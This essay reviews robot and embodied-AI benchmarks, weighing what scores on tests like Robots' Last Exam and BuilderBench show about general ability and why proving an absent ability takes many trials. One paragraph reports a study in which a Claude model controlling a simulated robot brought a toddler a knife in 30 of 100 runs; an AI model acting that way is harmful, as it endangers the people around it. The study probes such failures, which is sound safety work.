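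The researchers selected 5,070 candidate tasks that a robot might feasibly perform from a database of occupations. This defines the range of tasks more systematically than picking ones that suit the simulator, but the first round contains only 16 complete jobs in eight workplaces. An agent with access to the simulator's internal state completed each job before the job was added to the exam.

Nine models attempted the jobs once in each of two modes. In the first, the model controlled two free-floating grippers and a movable camera, with no arms to get in the way. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the second, the model controlled a simulated two-armed mobile robot, and no model completed any job.

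Fable 5.2 spent 38% of its tool calls on programming and files, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra sent the robot one command after another and wrote no programs. Fable 5.2 also took about five hours per job. The two models rank in the opposite order in AA-Robotics-Sim, which is a reason to doubt that both tests measure the same general ability. But each model made 16 attempts, so the difference between five successes and one could be luck.

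The exam also has 80 subtasks, each starting from a correct intermediate state, such as a cup already filled and in place. Opus 5.5 completed 39 of them (49%) but only two of 16 attempts at whole jobs. Sina Tech explains the drop by small errors that each step passes on to the next. Multiplying the success rates of the steps predicts a drop at least as large. If a job has five steps, as the totals suggest, and each works 49% of the time, the whole job would work about 2.8% of the time, or about half a success in 16 attempts. The subtask scores therefore don't support the claim that whole jobs require a further ability that the models lack.

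To check the simulated physics, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. They debugged the programs in simulation and ran them unchanged on a real robot, where 85.6% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate for each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. These results are encouraging for liquids and soft materials, but the programs were short, and making a latte takes many such steps in a row.

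### What the scores are evidence of

Researchers draw different conclusions from scores like these. Ghugare and colleagues, who built the block-stacking test *BuilderBench*, argue that building every possible structure takes too many skills to memorise in advance, so an agent that can build any structure it is given must be able to explore and discover.

A large number of structures does not by itself show that success carries over to new tasks. For example, one routine for picking up and placing a cube covers all of the roughly 75 million ways to place five identical cubes on a grid of 100 squares. The test should be judged by how many different ideas the structures require. Turning the base, adding a counterweight and using a scaffold are three such ideas, and an agent that has read about them could solve many unfamiliar structures by recombining them. That would be useful, but it is not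 the same as discovering new ideas by experiment.

The argument is also weaker for the 51 structures in the test than for the whole space of structures, because models may eventually memorise those 51, as Ghugare and colleagues concede. Generating new structures automatically, as *Kinetix* does with its levels, would be a good solution, but it is hard to check whether a random structure can be built.

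In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on eight activities, such as setting a table and doing a jigsaw puzzle, modelled on abilities that children develop by the age of six. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 24.53 out of 100. The researchers interpret this as a substantial gap between these models and general intelligence.

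Part of this reasoning is sound. If general intelligence includes what most six-year-olds can do, a system that can't do it isn't generally intelligent. The test also rules out some other explanations for failure, because the models received a list of objects with their positions and could call functions such as "move and pick up". But a low score still reflects both the model and those functions, and a child could struggle with the same functions. The comparison would be much stronger with scores from people using the same controls.

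The low scores also give little information about what the models lacked. On the button-understanding task, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 3.33, and no model scored above 5. A task that nearly every model fails can't distinguish a model that almost understands from one that understands nothing. The models are also more than a year old, so the result no longer describes the best systems.

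Jiang and colleagues are the most cautious. They argue that a benchmark score measures success under one fixed set-up, and that researchers routinely treat it as evidence of general ability without justification. Besides shortcuts, they list three common problems: score differences too small to be statistically significant, gradual overfitting as many teams tune their policies to the same test, and dependence on the source of the training data.

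A policy's scores on some tests can partly predict its scores on another. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) gave each policy a single ability rating and each task a difficulty. For 25 policies that had run at least two benchmarks, it hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from the others. The predicted average scores were off by about 6.8 points. That error is small for a policy that scores 60%, but too large to distinguish a policy that scores 2% from one that scores 6%. The finding also covers only robot manipulation, so it doesn't justify predictions about other skills, such as walking.

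Such relationships can also weaken. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot models, compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their scores on coding tests. Better coders generally controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra was rated 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, based on earlier models. That gap makes its expected odds of beating a given rival about nine times higher than predicted. Playground believes that laboratories have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If so, coding scores now predict robot skill less well than they did a few months ago, at least for the newest models.

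How a model acts in text can also fail to predict how it acts in a simulated body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they only read a description of the scenario. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

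The evidence best supports a position close to that of Jiang and colleagues, with some room for prediction. A score supports a claim about similar tasks, and that claim weakens as the tasks, bodies or models become less similar. Testers have to measure how fast it weakens.

### Why absence is harder to establish

An agent can load a dishwasher if it does so in some reasonable set-up, so repeated successes in one such set-up, without a shortcut, are enough to show that it can. To show that it cannot, a tester would have to rule out success in every reasonable set-up, including those with other harnesses, controls, time limits and amounts of practice, but a tester can try only a few of these.

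In Robots' Last Exam, for example, all nine models scored zero in the version with the robot's body. That result alone might have suggested that none could work through a whole job, but Fable 5.2 completed five jobs in the version with free grippers. Its zero with the robot's body is therefore better evidence of trouble controlling arms than of an inability to follow a long job.

A few genuine successes show that the success rate is above zero, but showing that it is close to zero takes many more trials. Each model failed all ten of its attempts at the laundry, for example, which by the Wilson interval is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%. A tester would need about 380 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%.

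Claims about general ability reverse part of this asymmetry. Such a claim covers every task in a range, so one task that the agent reliably fails disproves it, while no finite list of successes can prove it. The failure must still be due to the agent and not to the controls or the scoring rule, so the difficulty of showing that an ability is absent remains.

A finding of no progress can also be accurate for the models tested but a poor guide to later ones. According to Playground, the best systems made no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds on those tasks rose 21-fold.
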